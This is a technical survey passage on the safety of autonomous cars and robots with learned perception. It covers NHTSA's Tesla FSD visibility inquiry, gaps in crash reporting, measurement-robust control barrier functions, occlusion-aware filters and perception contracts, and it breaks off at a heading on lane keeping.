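Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into crashes involving FSD in reduced visibility. By the time it closed the first stage, the agency had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. It was also examining six others, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*.

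The inquiry focuses on software that is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which will assess whether the software detects the problem and alerts the driver early enough. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* lists sun glare and fog as typical causes of poor visibility and puts the number of vehicles involved at about 3.2 million. On 2 July 2026, the agency asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026).

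NHTSA has not published a timeline of what the cameras registered in these crashes, but the conditions suggest that the system detected an object too late or not at all. A second failure, in the monitor for degraded vision, would have made this more dangerous. The filter cannot distinguish a blinded camera from an empty road, so it depends on the monitor to detect the problem. If the monitor also fails, nothing prompts the filter or the driver to slow the car.

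### Gaps in the evidence

Investigators mostly write about crashes. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian but doesn't hit her, there is usually no report, so crash reports cannot show how often each type of failure occurs. Even a long record of minor crashes may give little warning of a fatal one. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Across all its test sites, the company had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

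Figures on exposure, meaning how far the cars drove and how often they met a given situation, are also incomplete. When NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, its initial report listed the number of relevant incidents as "unknown", according to 404 Media. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to FOX Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. The company had driven just over five million miles in total. If such collisions occur at random, the chance of at least one in five million miles is 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one, so a single crash does little to narrow the range.

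How much the public learns about a failure depends heavily on the company and the investigator. NTSB published the labels and predictions from Uber's system, timed to a tenth of a second. Much of Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash is redacted (Stanford CIS, 2024). In Waymo's recall report on gates and in Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* on the pullover, the field for the cause of the defect contains only "NR".

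Companies may also withhold facts from the regulator. In January 2024, a law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors reported that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. That November, Cruise admitted submitting a false report that left out key details of the crash to influence the federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine (Claims Journal, 2024). In the Tesla inquiry, NHTSA is concerned that the company may be under-reporting crashes in poor visibility (Electrek), so the count of nine may be too low.

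## Proofs that assume a bound on the perception error

Several theorems show that engineers who know a bound on the perception error can design for the worst case and keep a strict guarantee. The theorems are mathematically correct, so the open questions are how large an error they tolerate and how anyone can know the bound.

### Staying near the training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, treat a perception network as an imperfect sensor. If z is a camera image, the network's output is

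p(z) = Cx + e

Here x is the true state, the matrix C selects the part that the network estimates, such as the position, and e is the error. The team doesn't assume that e is small for every image. The assumption is that it is at most R₀ at the states where the training images were taken, and that it changes by at most S per metre as the machine moves away from them. At a distance D from the nearest training state, this gives

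‖e‖ ≤ R₀ + S·D

The machine therefore has to stay near the training states, but perception errors steer it away from them. If the dynamics and the controller are linear, the distance grows at most in proportion to the largest error:

D ≤ D₀ + G·‖e‖

D₀ is the largest distance with perfect perception, and G measures how strongly the controller turns perception errors into motion. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

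‖e‖ ≤ (R₀ + S·D₀) / (1 − S·G)

provided that S·G is less than 1. Suppose R₀ is 0.1 metres, S is 0.2, D₀ is 0.5 metres and G is 2. The error then never exceeds 0.33 metres, and the machine never strays more than 1.17 metres from the training data, so S has to be valid at least that far out. If S were 0.5, the product S·G would be 1 and there would be no bound, because each error could push the machine to a place where the next error is larger.

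This result covers the closed loop, unlike a benchmark score. Engineers can lower G by making the controller react less to each measurement, but the machine then follows its planned path less closely. Dean and colleagues prove that the limit on S·G is necessary for one class of systems, because if the product reaches 1, some error function with slope S makes the system unstable.

They tested the method in a driving simulator, with a simplified car that followed a fixed route using a dashboard camera. In 200 runs, standard controllers drifted away from the training data until perception failed, while controllers constrained by the limit stayed close to the data.

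In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to machines with nonlinear dynamics. Their error bound varies with the state, so the controller can choose a route where the camera provides better information. They tested it on a simulated car and quadrotor, and on a real wheeled robot that steered by its own camera. The guarantee still depends on error bounds that they calibrated from data.

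### Tightening the filter's condition

A year after the first paper, Dean and colleagues carried the idea over to safety filters with the measurement-robust CBF. At the true state x, the ordinary CBF condition is

c(x, u) = a(x) + b(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The term a(x) is the rate at which h changes without any command, and b(x) is the effect of the command on that rate. The filter has only the estimate x̂, which lies within ε of x. Let L_a, L_b and L_α be the Lipschitz constants, or maximum slopes, of a(x), b(x) and α(h(x)). Replacing x̂ with x then changes the first term by at most L_a·ε, the second by at most L_b·ε·‖u‖ and the third by at most L_α·ε, so

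c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − ε(L_a + L_α + L_b‖u‖)

The filter therefore enforces a tighter condition at the estimate:

c(x̂, u) ≥ ε(L_a + L_α + L_b‖u‖)

Any command that satisfies the stricter condition also satisfies the original condition at the true state, as long as that state is within ε of the estimate. The usual invariance proof then applies.

For the robot at the wall, a is zero and b is −1 everywhere, so L_a and L_b are both zero. With α = 1 per second, the third term is d − 0.5, which has a slope of 1. The theorem then gives the same rule as subtracting ε from every reported distance:

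u ≤ d̂ − 0.5 − ε

With ε = 0.3, this cancels the 0.3-metre overestimate, but it still cannot help with a wall that the network doesn't report.

The term with ‖u‖ matters when a robot moves in a plane. A robot that is wrong about its position is also wrong about the direction of a nearby post, so a command that seems to lead past the post may point partly at it. This error does more harm at higher speeds, so the filter has to limit speed as well as direction. The quadratic program then becomes a second-order cone program, which is slightly harder to solve.

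### When no command satisfies the condition

A large ε can make the tightened condition impossible to satisfy. Dean and colleagues show that a solution exists if

ε < max{ ‖b(x̂)‖ / L_b , (a(x̂) + α(h(x̂))) / (L_a + L_α) }

Below the first value, the filter's estimate of a command's effect is accurate enough that a sufficiently strong command will satisfy the condition. Below the second value, the machine satisfies the condition without any command.

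Suppose a robot commands its own velocity near a round post of radius r, and h is its distance from the post's surface. The maximum slope L_b is then 1/r, because the direction to the post changes fastest right next to it. The criterion simplifies to

ε < max{ r, h(x̂) }

For a chair leg with a radius of 2 centimetres and an ε of 0.3 metres, the condition has no solution once the estimated clearance falls below 0.3 metres. The robot might be on either side of the leg, so no direction is certain to lead away from it.

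The robot also becomes very slow long before that. At an estimated clearance of 1.3 metres, with α = 1, an ordinary filter lets it approach at 1.3 metres per second. The tightened condition allows only 6 centimetres per second towards the leg and 7 away from it. These limits are so low because the formula uses the steepest slope everywhere, although that slope occurs only at the surface of the leg. An engineer could model the leg as a post with a radius of 0.32 metres, which would make the condition solvable at any distance, but the robot would then have to stay farther away.

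The criterion also assumes that the motors can carry out any command. When ε is 0.3 and the network estimates 0.7 metres, the rule requires u ≤ −0.1, so the robot at the wall has no valid command if it can't reverse. In such cases, Dean and colleagues use the workaround that Derajić describes and let the software violate the condition at a penalty, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

### A Segway that must stop in time

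The measurement-robust filter was first tested on a simulated Segway. A model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the Segway's position and tilt from a fixed camera. With the error bound ε set to 0.2, the Segway stayed within its tilt limits, but it exceeded them with an ordinary CBF filter. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the bound that the theorem assumes.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, moved the test to a real Segway that had to stop within 2 metres of the origin of its starting area. A Segway has to lean back before it can stop, so their filter simulates a braking manoeuvre over the next second and checks that the Segway would stay within the limit throughout and end in a state from which it can balance safely. The filter applies the tightened condition at several moments of this manoeuvre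 and solves the resulting problem 250 times a second.

A stereo camera with built-in tracking software estimated the position. The team set ε to 0.4 metres based on comparisons with a motion-capture system. They then drove the Segway towards a wall of boxes at its top speed of 1 metre per second. With the ordinary filter, the true position crossed the limit after 6.7 seconds, although the estimated position stayed within it. Both positions stayed within the limit when the team used the robust filter.

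The experiment shows that the method can run on real hardware and correct a real camera error. But it covered only one scenario, and the team knew the limit's position beforehand, so the camera never had to find an obstacle.

The filter also needs the maximum slopes. In both Segway studies, the teams estimated some of them by computing slopes at sampled states and taking the largest. The true maximum may lie between the samples, so even with a correct ε, the proof depends on estimates that could be too small.

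### A robot that learns its own stereo error

A fixed ε has to be large enough for the worst surroundings the robot will meet, so the robot is too cautious elsewhere. *Self-Supervised Online Learning for Safety-Critical Control using Stereo Vision* (Cosner, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-legged robot that adjusts its error estimate as it walks, without measuring true distances.

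The robot has three evenly spaced cameras. If a point shifts by 10 pixels between the left and centre images, it should shift by 20 between the left and right ones. If the software finds a shift of 17 between the left and right images, at least one of the matches is wrong. A small network learns which kinds of surface produce such mismatches and predicts a range of possible errors for each pixel. The filter turns this range into a separate ε for each pixel and keeps the robot away from every point that might be too close. It treats each pixel as a possible obstacle, so it doesn't need an object detector.

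The team had the robot walk at 0.2 metres per second towards a tree, a backpack, a chair and a glass window, and required it to stay 0.33 metres away. They compared three filters:

| Filter | Result with the four obstacles |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | Walked into all four |
| Error network trained beforehand on 6,000 sets of images | Safe, but stopped too early |
| The same network, still learning during the walk | Generally safe, and came close to the limit except at the window |

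With the third filter, the robot sometimes crossed the limit slightly and then corrected itself. At the window, the uncertainty was so high that the robot backed away from the limit.

The method's proof holds only if the network predicts the distribution of errors exactly and the filter covers all of it. Neither condition held in the test, because the network was still learning and the team set the coverage level to 99%. Comparing the three images also cannot reveal an error they share. If all three images are matched on the room behind a window, the shifts add up and the method does not detect the glass.

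### Filters for larger errors

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) explains why existing filters work poorly when errors are large. Some check the CBF condition only at the estimate and subtract a margin. A valid margin may be impossible to find, and simpler margins that don't grow with the error allow collisions. Other filters require a single command to be safe for every state the machine might be in. If the obstacle could be slightly to the left or right, steering either way is unsafe for some of those states, so the machine slows down or gets stuck.

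Their first filter, the drift-measurement-robust CBF (DMR-CBF), combines the two approaches. It enforces

min over s of [a(s) + α(h(s))] + b(x̂)u ≥ 0

where s ranges over all the states consistent with the estimate. The filter thus takes the worst case for everything except the effect of the command, which it evaluates only at the estimate. This lets it commit to one side of the obstacle.

It also leaves a gap in the proof, because b(x)u at the true state may be smaller than b(x̂)u. Rober and colleagues therefore add a check after the filter has chosen a command. They compute G(u), the most by which b(x̂)u could exceed b(x)u. If the left-hand side of the condition is at least G(u), the command is provably safe.

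This check is least likely to pass when the filter has to change a command. A filter that changes a command as little as possible stops as soon as the condition holds, which leaves the left-hand side at zero. The check then passes only if G(u) is also zero, meaning the estimate is already the worst case for the command's effect. That is always true at the wall, where b is constant, but rarely when a machine is steering around an obstacle. The paper reports how often the machines collided but not how often the check passed.

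The second filter, the neural measurement-robust CBF (NMR-CBF), replaces the worst-case calculation with a network that outputs a margin, and it has no formal guarantee. The network first learns to imitate the DMR-CBF. Further training in simulation penalises it for collisions, unnecessary corrections and large margins.

The team first simulated a double integrator, a point that accelerates on command, with a round obstacle between it and its goal. They gave each run a random error within the bound and held it constant throughout the run. They tested 1,000 starting positions at each of six error levels, up to 0.5 metres in position. There were no collisions with either new filter. A comparison filter with an adaptive margin also had none at levels up to 0.2 metres, but it failed increasingly often from 0.3 metres.

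They repeated the test on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. The collision figures are shares of 1,000 runs, and ε sets the size of the errors.

| Filter | Collisions, ε = 0.1 | Collisions, ε = 0.3 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Small fixed margin | 0% | 15.5% | 0.51 ms |
| Large fixed margin | 0% | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
| Adaptive margin | 0% | 15.7% | 0.54 ms |
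| Safe for every possible state | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The filter that looks for a command safe for every possible state also avoided all collisions, but it failed to reach the goal in time in 2% to 3% of runs and needed far more computation. Zero collisions in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%. The comparison doesn't include the original measurement-robust CBF.

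Finally, a real four-legged robot walked past two obstacles ten times with each of two filters. It hit an obstacle in three of the runs that used an ordinary CBF and in none that used the NMR-CBF. If the filters were equally good, all three collisions would happen with the ordinary one about 10% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The recorded paths make the explanation more convincing, since they show that the ordinary filter was using an inaccurate position for the robot.

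None of these tests involved a perception network. In simulation, the errors were random numbers within the bound. The real robot estimated its position from its joints and motion sensors, and the team added an error of 15 centimetres. They set the bound to cover this error and the drift measured in earlier runs. The tests therefore show how well the filters work when the error stays within the bound.

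### Where the bound comes from

One source for ε is the density of the training data. Dean and colleagues consider models whose error at a state satisfies

‖e‖ ≤ K·γ + σ/√N

N is the number of training images taken within a distance γ of that state, K describes how quickly the right answer changes between neighbouring images, and σ depends on the noise in the training labels. With K = 1, γ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, an error below 0.2 requires at least 12 nearby images, and an error below 0.1 requires more than 100. Engineers can therefore work out the error the filter tolerates at each state and collect more images where it tolerates less.

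*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* instead estimates the slope S by taking additional images around each training state. Sampling ten values of each variable takes 100 images for a state with two variables and a trillion for one with 12, such as the quadrotor's. The calculation also assumes a limit on how abruptly the error can change between those images. A network that suddenly switches from responding to a window frame to responding to the room behind the glass could exceed this limit.

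The proofs of such bounds cover simpler models than most modern networks. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2021) proves an error bound for kernel regression, a method that estimates a new answer from similar training examples. The bound holds across a whole region if the training data cover that region densely enough.

The bound can also come from the largest error in a held-out test set, which is data the network did not see during training. The Segway's 0.4 metres came from a similar source. As with benchmarks, later errors can exceed that maximum. Dean and colleagues warned in 2019 that resampling the test data, a common way to estimate uncertainty, does not generally give a reliable estimate of the maximum error. Some other measures of rare large errors need billions of samples to reach 99.999% reliability. A new controller also takes the machine to different places, where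 its camera records images that differ from those in the test set.

Engineers can use conformal prediction to get a bound that holds only with a chosen probability, or they can compute a bound from the network's weights. Both approaches need assumptions about the images the machine will encounter.

### Wider margins for unfamiliar inputs

A bound measured on ordinary data may be far too small for a new kind of obstacle or for fog. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) therefore increases ε when an input looks unfamiliar, using an uncertainty score computed in one of two ways. An ensemble measures the disagreement among five separately trained networks, much as UNISafe does. SCOD requires less computation because it uses only one network, and it estimates how well the training data determined the weights that matter for the new input.

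To turn the score into a distance, they run the network on calibration data with known answers and find the largest ratio φ of error to score. In use, the margin is

ε(y) = φ · score(y)

The filter puts this ε into the measurement-robust condition and needs no true distances once the robot is in use. With SCOD on a simulated race car, the typical margin for distance was about 0.16 metres on familiar inputs. The average score was roughly 2.5 times higher on unfamiliar inputs, which raises the margin to about 0.4 metres.

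The car's network had learned to estimate the distance and direction of small round obstacles from laser scans. Yun and Azizan then tested it with much larger squares, triangles and stars, in 1,000 runs per filter:

| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided | Steps with the true distance inside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | no margin |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.6% |
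| The same, with practically all calibration data | 28.3% | 71.7% | 0% | 57.3% |
| ATOM-CBF with ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.3% |

The measurement-robust proof requires the error to stay within the margin at every step. The filter with SCOD performed best, but the last column shows that the true distance was outside its margin in about four steps out of five. The filter's combined margin for distance and direction is only about 11% larger than the one for distance, so the premise was probably false most of the time, and the theorem does not explain the filter's performance. The wider margin still prevented collisions in these scenes by making the car turn earlier.

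The SCOD filter also performed well partly because Yun and Azizan left out some of the calibration data. They removed inputs with unusually high or low scores, about 15% of the total, because a very low score combined with an ordinary error makes φ very large. A safety margin ought to cover cases like this, where the network is wrong but the score is too low to indicate a problem. With nearly all the data included, φ for distance more than doubled, and the car got stuck in most runs.

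The margin is therefore an estimate rather than a proved bound. Yun and Azizan acknowledge this and describe their results as empirical safety assurances. They note that guarantees based on calibration data no longer hold when inputs come from a different distribution, and that there is no evidence that such scores are directly related to the size of the errors.

A second simulation used a four-legged robot with a camera. Its network had learned from clear images of a sphere and was tested on a cube in fog. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs with an ordinary CBF and in none with either version of ATOM-CBF. The controller steered the robot toward a collision and there was no goal to reach, so the test doesn't measure how much useful movement the filters prevented.

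Both simulations had exactly one obstacle, the filter was given its radius, and the network always output a distance and direction for it. The tests therefore could not include cases where the network misses an object, and a wider margin does not help in those cases.

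## Proofs that account for what the sensors cannot see

Even a perfect network cannot measure the distance to a cyclist behind a truck. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions in 2023 and 2024 between Waymo cars and road users hidden behind other vehicles: a car behind a city bus, a cyclist behind a delivery truck and a turning vehicle behind an SUV. The injuries were minor, and the official reports assign no blame.

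Some proofs cover such cases by treating space as occupied unless the sensors have shown it to be free, whereas an ordinary filter treats space as free unless the software has found something there. These methods place a hypothetical object at the edge of every unseen region, let it come out at an assumed top speed, and allow the robot to continue only while it could still stop or get away.

### How much clear space a robot needs

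A robot that travels at speed v and brakes at rate a stops after v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres. An object that approaches head-on at speed w covers w·v/a metres in the same time, so the robot needs a visible gap of at least

G = v²/(2a) + w·v/a

The braking robot from the earlier examples, with v = 2 metres per second and a = 2 metres per second squared, needs 1 metre to stop for a wall. If a person walking at w = 1.5 metres per second could come around the corner, the robot needs 2.5 metres. A reaction time of t seconds adds (v + w)·t, or 0.7 metres for a delay of 0.2 seconds.

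Solving for v gives the highest speed that a given gap allows:

v = √(w² + 2aG) − w

If the robot can see 1 metre, it may travel at 2 metres per second when nothing behind the corner can move, but only at 1 metre per second when someone might walk out. Even if it can see 2.5 metres, the limit drops to 0.92 metres per second when someone might run out at 5 metres per second.

The formula only ensures that the robot has stopped by the time the person reaches it. *OA-MPC* (Firoozi, Mir and colleagues, 2022) counts this as safe, on the grounds that a pedestrian who walks into a stopped car is unlikely to suffer a major injury and is at fault. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) calls it a weak guarantee, because other vehicles may be unable to avoid the stopped car. Its tests do not count a car as safe if it has stopped in a junction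 or an oncoming lane.

### Hidden traffic on a map

Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, applied the idea to city traffic. Their software finds where the edge of the visible area crosses a lane on the map. It keeps the edges that could hide traffic with right of way and puts one virtual vehicle at each. Because the state of any hidden traffic is unknown, the software gives each virtual vehicle a range of positions and headings, and a range of speeds from zero to 110% of the speed limit. It then computes everywhere the vehicle could be at each later moment.

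The car may follow its planned path for one more step only if it could then brake without entering any of these regions. Otherwise it carries out the braking manoeuvre it verified one step earlier. If the car starts with a safe manoeuvre, it therefore always has one.

In one simulation, a car approached a T-junction at 9 metres per second with a container blocking its view of the main road. When the software ignored hidden traffic, the car detected another vehicle after 2.1 seconds and braked as hard as it could, but too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. When the software included the virtual vehicle, the car slowed down early and stopped. Even when the main road was empty, the car still had to slow to about 2.4 metres per second before it could see far enough to merge.

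Firoozi and colleagues developed a version for places without a lane map. It assumes that a hidden pedestrian can move in any direction at top speed, so the forbidden regions grow outwards from every edge of the visible area. Each plan must end with the robot stopped, but the robot carries out only the first step before planning again, so it rarely actually stops.

### OcclusionCBF

Both methods build the safety check into a planner, whereas *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) turns it into a filter that works with any planner. After each new observation, the software draws a convex polygon around every region that could hide an obstacle. To find where that obstacle could be s seconds later, it moves each side of the polygon outwards by w·s, plus a fixed radius for the size of the robot and the obstacle.

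The filter then simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as braking and moving away from the nearest hidden regions. Throughout the simulation, the robot must stay outside the polygons, which grow as the simulation runs. It must also end in a terminal set, which contains states from which the same manoeuvre would keep it safe afterwards.

For a future time τ, let ξ(τ) be the margin between the simulated robot and a polygon at that time. The filter picks the command closest to the planner's that satisfies

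dξ(τ)/dt ≥ −α(ξ(τ))

for every polygon and every τ up to the end of the manoeuvre, along with a similar condition for the terminal set. This is the CBF condition applied to the backup manoeuvre instead of the current position, and the command still enters it linearly.

Ordinary CBF filters can reach a state where no available command satisfies the condition, but here the backup command always satisfies it. If the robot follows the manoeuvre it has just simulated, its predicted position at time τ does not change. The polygon predicted for time τ does not change either, because the growth since the last observation exactly offsets the shorter look-ahead. Every ξ is then constant, which satisfies the condition.

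The theorem guarantees that the optimisation problem always has a solution and that the robot avoids every hidden obstacle whose motion the prediction covers. It requires that the polygons contain all hidden obstacles, that none of these obstacles exceeds the assumed top speed and that the terminal set is valid. The robot must also have a valid backup manoeuvre immediately after each new observation. This last requirement rules out the bad jump in h by assumption, although a passing van can cause one by creating a new hidden region between observations. The proof also needs the condition to hold at every moment, but the software checks it only at sampled moments.

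Kim and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated robots with a top speed of 1 metre per second. One accelerated on command, and the other steered like a wheeled robot. For each robot and number of obstacles, they ran 100 random scenes in which moving obstacles hid one another. In the most crowded scenes, the accelerating robot completed its route in 70% of runs and the wheeled one in 86%. In the other runs, the robot collided or the filter found no valid command.

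The theorem does not apply to these runs, because their terminal set does not meet the theorem's requirement. The set depends only on the robot's distance from the polygons. A robot at the edge of the set could be standing still while a polygon grows towards it at 1 metre per second, and the robot would then leave the set immediately. The results are evidence of how well the filter works in practice. It did better than the five methods it was compared with, at every density.

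One of the five was an ordinary CBF filter that considered only visible obstacles. The other four were planners, including *OA-MPC*, which was at a disadvantage because it is designed for settings where only fixed structures block the view. Another planner, from *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), derives speed limits from hypothetical vehicles and plans both an exploratory path and a fallback. OcclusionCBF took 1.6 to 4.5 milliseconds per command on average, compared with 7 to 187 for the planners.

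The team also staged a blind crossing, where a wall hid two small wheeled robots from each other. With the ordinary filter, one robot reacted too late and hit the other. With OcclusionCBF, it steered away from the hidden area before it could see anything there, and reached its goal. The paper describes this as a demonstration and gives no collision counts.

### Limited range without hidden objects

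A sensor with limited range also leaves space unseen, but if all obstacles are stationary, the problem is easier. Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, multiply the CBF condition by a gate γ(h):

γ(h)·(ḣ + α(h)) ≥ 0

The gate is 0 when h is at least δ, the range at which the robot perceives an obstacle, and rises smoothly to 1 near the obstacle. The robot stays safe because Nagumo's condition matters only at the boundary, where the gate is 1.

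The command can jump when the gate switches on, although the paper states that it changes continuously. Multiplying an inequality by a positive number leaves it unchanged, so the whole constraint applies as soon as h falls below δ. If δ is 1 metre, α is 1 and the planner drives the robot toward the wall at 3 metres per second, the commanded speed drops instantly from 3 to 1.

A second design in the paper solves this by replacing the constraint with a penalty. For the robot at the wall, whenever the planner's command u₀ is above the CBF limit, the filter blends the two:

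u = u₀ − φ(h)·(u₀ − αh)

The weight φ rises smoothly from 0 at h = δ to 1 at h = 0. Halfway between these points, the robot still drives at 1.75 metres per second, while an ordinary filter would allow 0.5, but it slows to zero by the limit. Simulated ground robots and drones could follow such a command more accurately because it has no sudden changes.

Both proofs assume that the motors can carry out any command, but a robot that needs a metre to stop is not safe with a sensor range of half a metre, whatever the shape of the gate. The filters also do not account for a person hidden behind a corner, who first appears well inside the sensor's range.

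### Driving less cautiously

Accounting for hidden objects slows the car down and would make some roads practically unusable. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) warns that without further assumptions about these objects, driving becomes "over defensive" and unnatural. Zhang and Fisac simulated a car that avoided every place a hidden vehicle could reach over its whole planning horizon. It always froze before a partly hidden junction and never overtook a slow truck.

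Part of the discomfort comes from relying on the filter alone. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill, where it could see only 15 metres ahead. The car braked at 5 metres per second squared after a 0.2-second delay, so it could stop for a stationary vehicle only if travelling below about 11.3 metres per second. The planner's target speed was 15 metres per second. With a filter alone, the car kept its speed for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not anything was ahead. On an empty road, it then accelerated rapidly until the filter restricted it again. When the planner took the filter into account, the car slowed gradually beforehand and could still stop if a vehicle appeared.

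Zhang and Fisac make the car less cautious about hidden vehicles. The car will see a hidden vehicle at some point and can then respond to what the vehicle actually does, so it doesn't have to guard in advance against everything the vehicle might do. They treat the problem as a pursuit game and compare two sets of states: those a hidden vehicle could reach without being seen, and those from which it could force a collision even after the car has seen it. The car is safe as long as the two sets never overlap.

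This lets the car move to see more. To overtake the truck, it first dropped back for a better view, then moved into the oncoming lane and held its speed while it could still return. When the road was clear for long enough, it accelerated past. When an oncoming vehicle appeared before then, it braked and moved back behind the truck. At the junction, it either accelerated through or stopped and edged forward, depending on when it saw the other vehicle. The analysis allows for one hidden opponent at a time, and the car has to avoid the full reachable sets of any others.

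The robot can also use what it saw earlier to narrow down where hidden objects could be. Suppose it could see 4 metres into an empty side passage until a van blocked its view one second ago. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second can have come at most 1.5 metres down the passage since then, so the nearest 2.5 metres are still clear. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) applies this reasoning at every step. It requires a hidden object to be outside the space that is visibly free now and within reach of a place where it could have been hidden a moment ago.

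How much remembering earlier frames helps depends on the scene. Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, tested this on eight recorded traffic scenes. Remembering 20 earlier frames instead of one removed 18% of the possible hidden road users on average, with a range of 5% to 35% across scenes. The reduction was smallest where the same areas stayed hidden throughout. Their method samples a finite number of possibilities, so it gives no formal guarantee.

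Memory can also prevent the bad jump at a new observation. Firoozi and colleagues prove that if the software combines each observation with its earlier predictions in this way, the space it considers safe at a given future time never shrinks. A plan that was safe before the update therefore remains safe after it, provided the sensors never rule out a place where someone is.

### What has to be true about the hidden space

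The assumed top speed is the easiest premise to state and one of the easiest to break. If the robot has left a gap of 2.5 metres for a walker and a runner comes out at 3 metres per second, the two collide after 0.56 seconds, while the robot is still moving at 0.87 metres per second. *Safe, Deterministic Trajectory Planning for Unstructured and Partially Occluded Environments* (2021), which tests such planning in car parks, likewise guarantees safety only if pedestrians stay below a certain speed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* defines when a hidden vehicle's speed is unreasonable, which may settle who is to blame for a collision but does not prevent it.

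The software must also correctly identify which spaces could hide someone. Orzechowski and colleagues consider only lanes with right of way, so their virtual vehicles don't represent a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* divides the map into areas and assumes that hidden objects do not cross from one to another. Each of these restrictions lets the car drive faster but adds a way for the proof to fail.

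Most of this work assumes the third premise, which concerns learned perception. Orzechowski and colleagues, Zhang and Fisac, and Nyberg and colleagues all assume perfect perception of everything in the line of sight. In the random tests of OcclusionCBF, the simulator supplied the exact position and speed of each obstacle as soon as it became visible. A real network can fail to detect a person in plain view. If the software then labels that space as free, it places no hypothetical person there either.

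The risk of mistaking occupied space for free space depends on what counts as evidence that space is free. Tan and colleagues count an area as free if a road user there should have been visible and the software has detected none, so whenever the software misses such a road user, it counts an occupied area as free. A stricter rule accepts only space that a laser beam has crossed. A person the software doesn't recognise still blocks the beam, so the place where they stand is not counted as free. This rule fails on glass, which the beam can pass through.

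Even a good detector may respond late to someone coming out from behind a van, because only an arm or a shoulder is visible at first, and detection rates are lower for partly hidden objects. A delay of half a second adds 1.75 metres to the 2.5-metre gap. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a strip along the edge of the visible area as hidden too. This would allow for small errors in the edge's position, but not for a person the network misses in the middle of the picture.

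The effect of such a miss lasts longer when the filter has memory. Suppose the network fails to detect a person in a doorway just before a van blocks the view. A filter without memory would treat the hidden doorway as possibly occupied, but one that remembers it as clear would rule out a person there and let the robot pass too fast to stop in time.

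## Perception contracts and how they are tested

A filter built on an error bound ε treats a 30-centimetre error the same way everywhere. For the robot at the wall, such an error does no harm at three metres but breaks the rule at half a metre. A perception contract takes account of this difference. It is a map M that assigns to each true state x the set of outputs that the perception software may produce there, and it has to meet two conditions:

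conformance: for every state x in R and every environment e in E, the real output p(x, e) lies in M(x)

correctness: for every state x in R, every output in M(x) leads to a next state that is also in R

Here R is the set of states that the machine must not leave, and E is a range of conditions such as lighting or fog. If the machine is in R, conformance ensures that the output is in M(x), and correctness then ensures that the next state is also in R. The same argument applies at each later step, so the machine stays in R for as long as it runs.

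Suppose the robot at the wall sets its speed twice a second to d̂ − 0.5, where d̂ is the reported distance. In half a second it covers (d̂ − 0.5)/2 metres, and it may cover at most d − 0.5, so correctness requires

d̂ − d ≤ d − 0.5

The contract therefore allows the network to overestimate the distance by up to the remaining margin, which is 2.5 metres at a distance of 3 metres, 0.5 metres at 1 metre and zero at the limit. A contract can also cover cases where the network fails to detect a wall, which ε cannot. If the planner never commands more than 1 metre per second, the robot travels at most 0.5 metres before the next image, so "no wall" is an acceptable output only when the wall is at least 1 metre away.

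No real network has zero error at the limit. If the filter subtracts 0.1 metres from every report, the allowed overestimate grows by 0.1 metres at every distance, and the robot stops earlier. Every contract involves this trade-off, because a larger M makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) explains why the two conditions need different methods. Correctness concerns the controller and the machine's motion, so engineers can prove it with existing tools. Without a mathematical model of the camera, nobody can formally specify which images belong to which true state, so engineers can only test conformance on examples.

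### A contract for lane keeping

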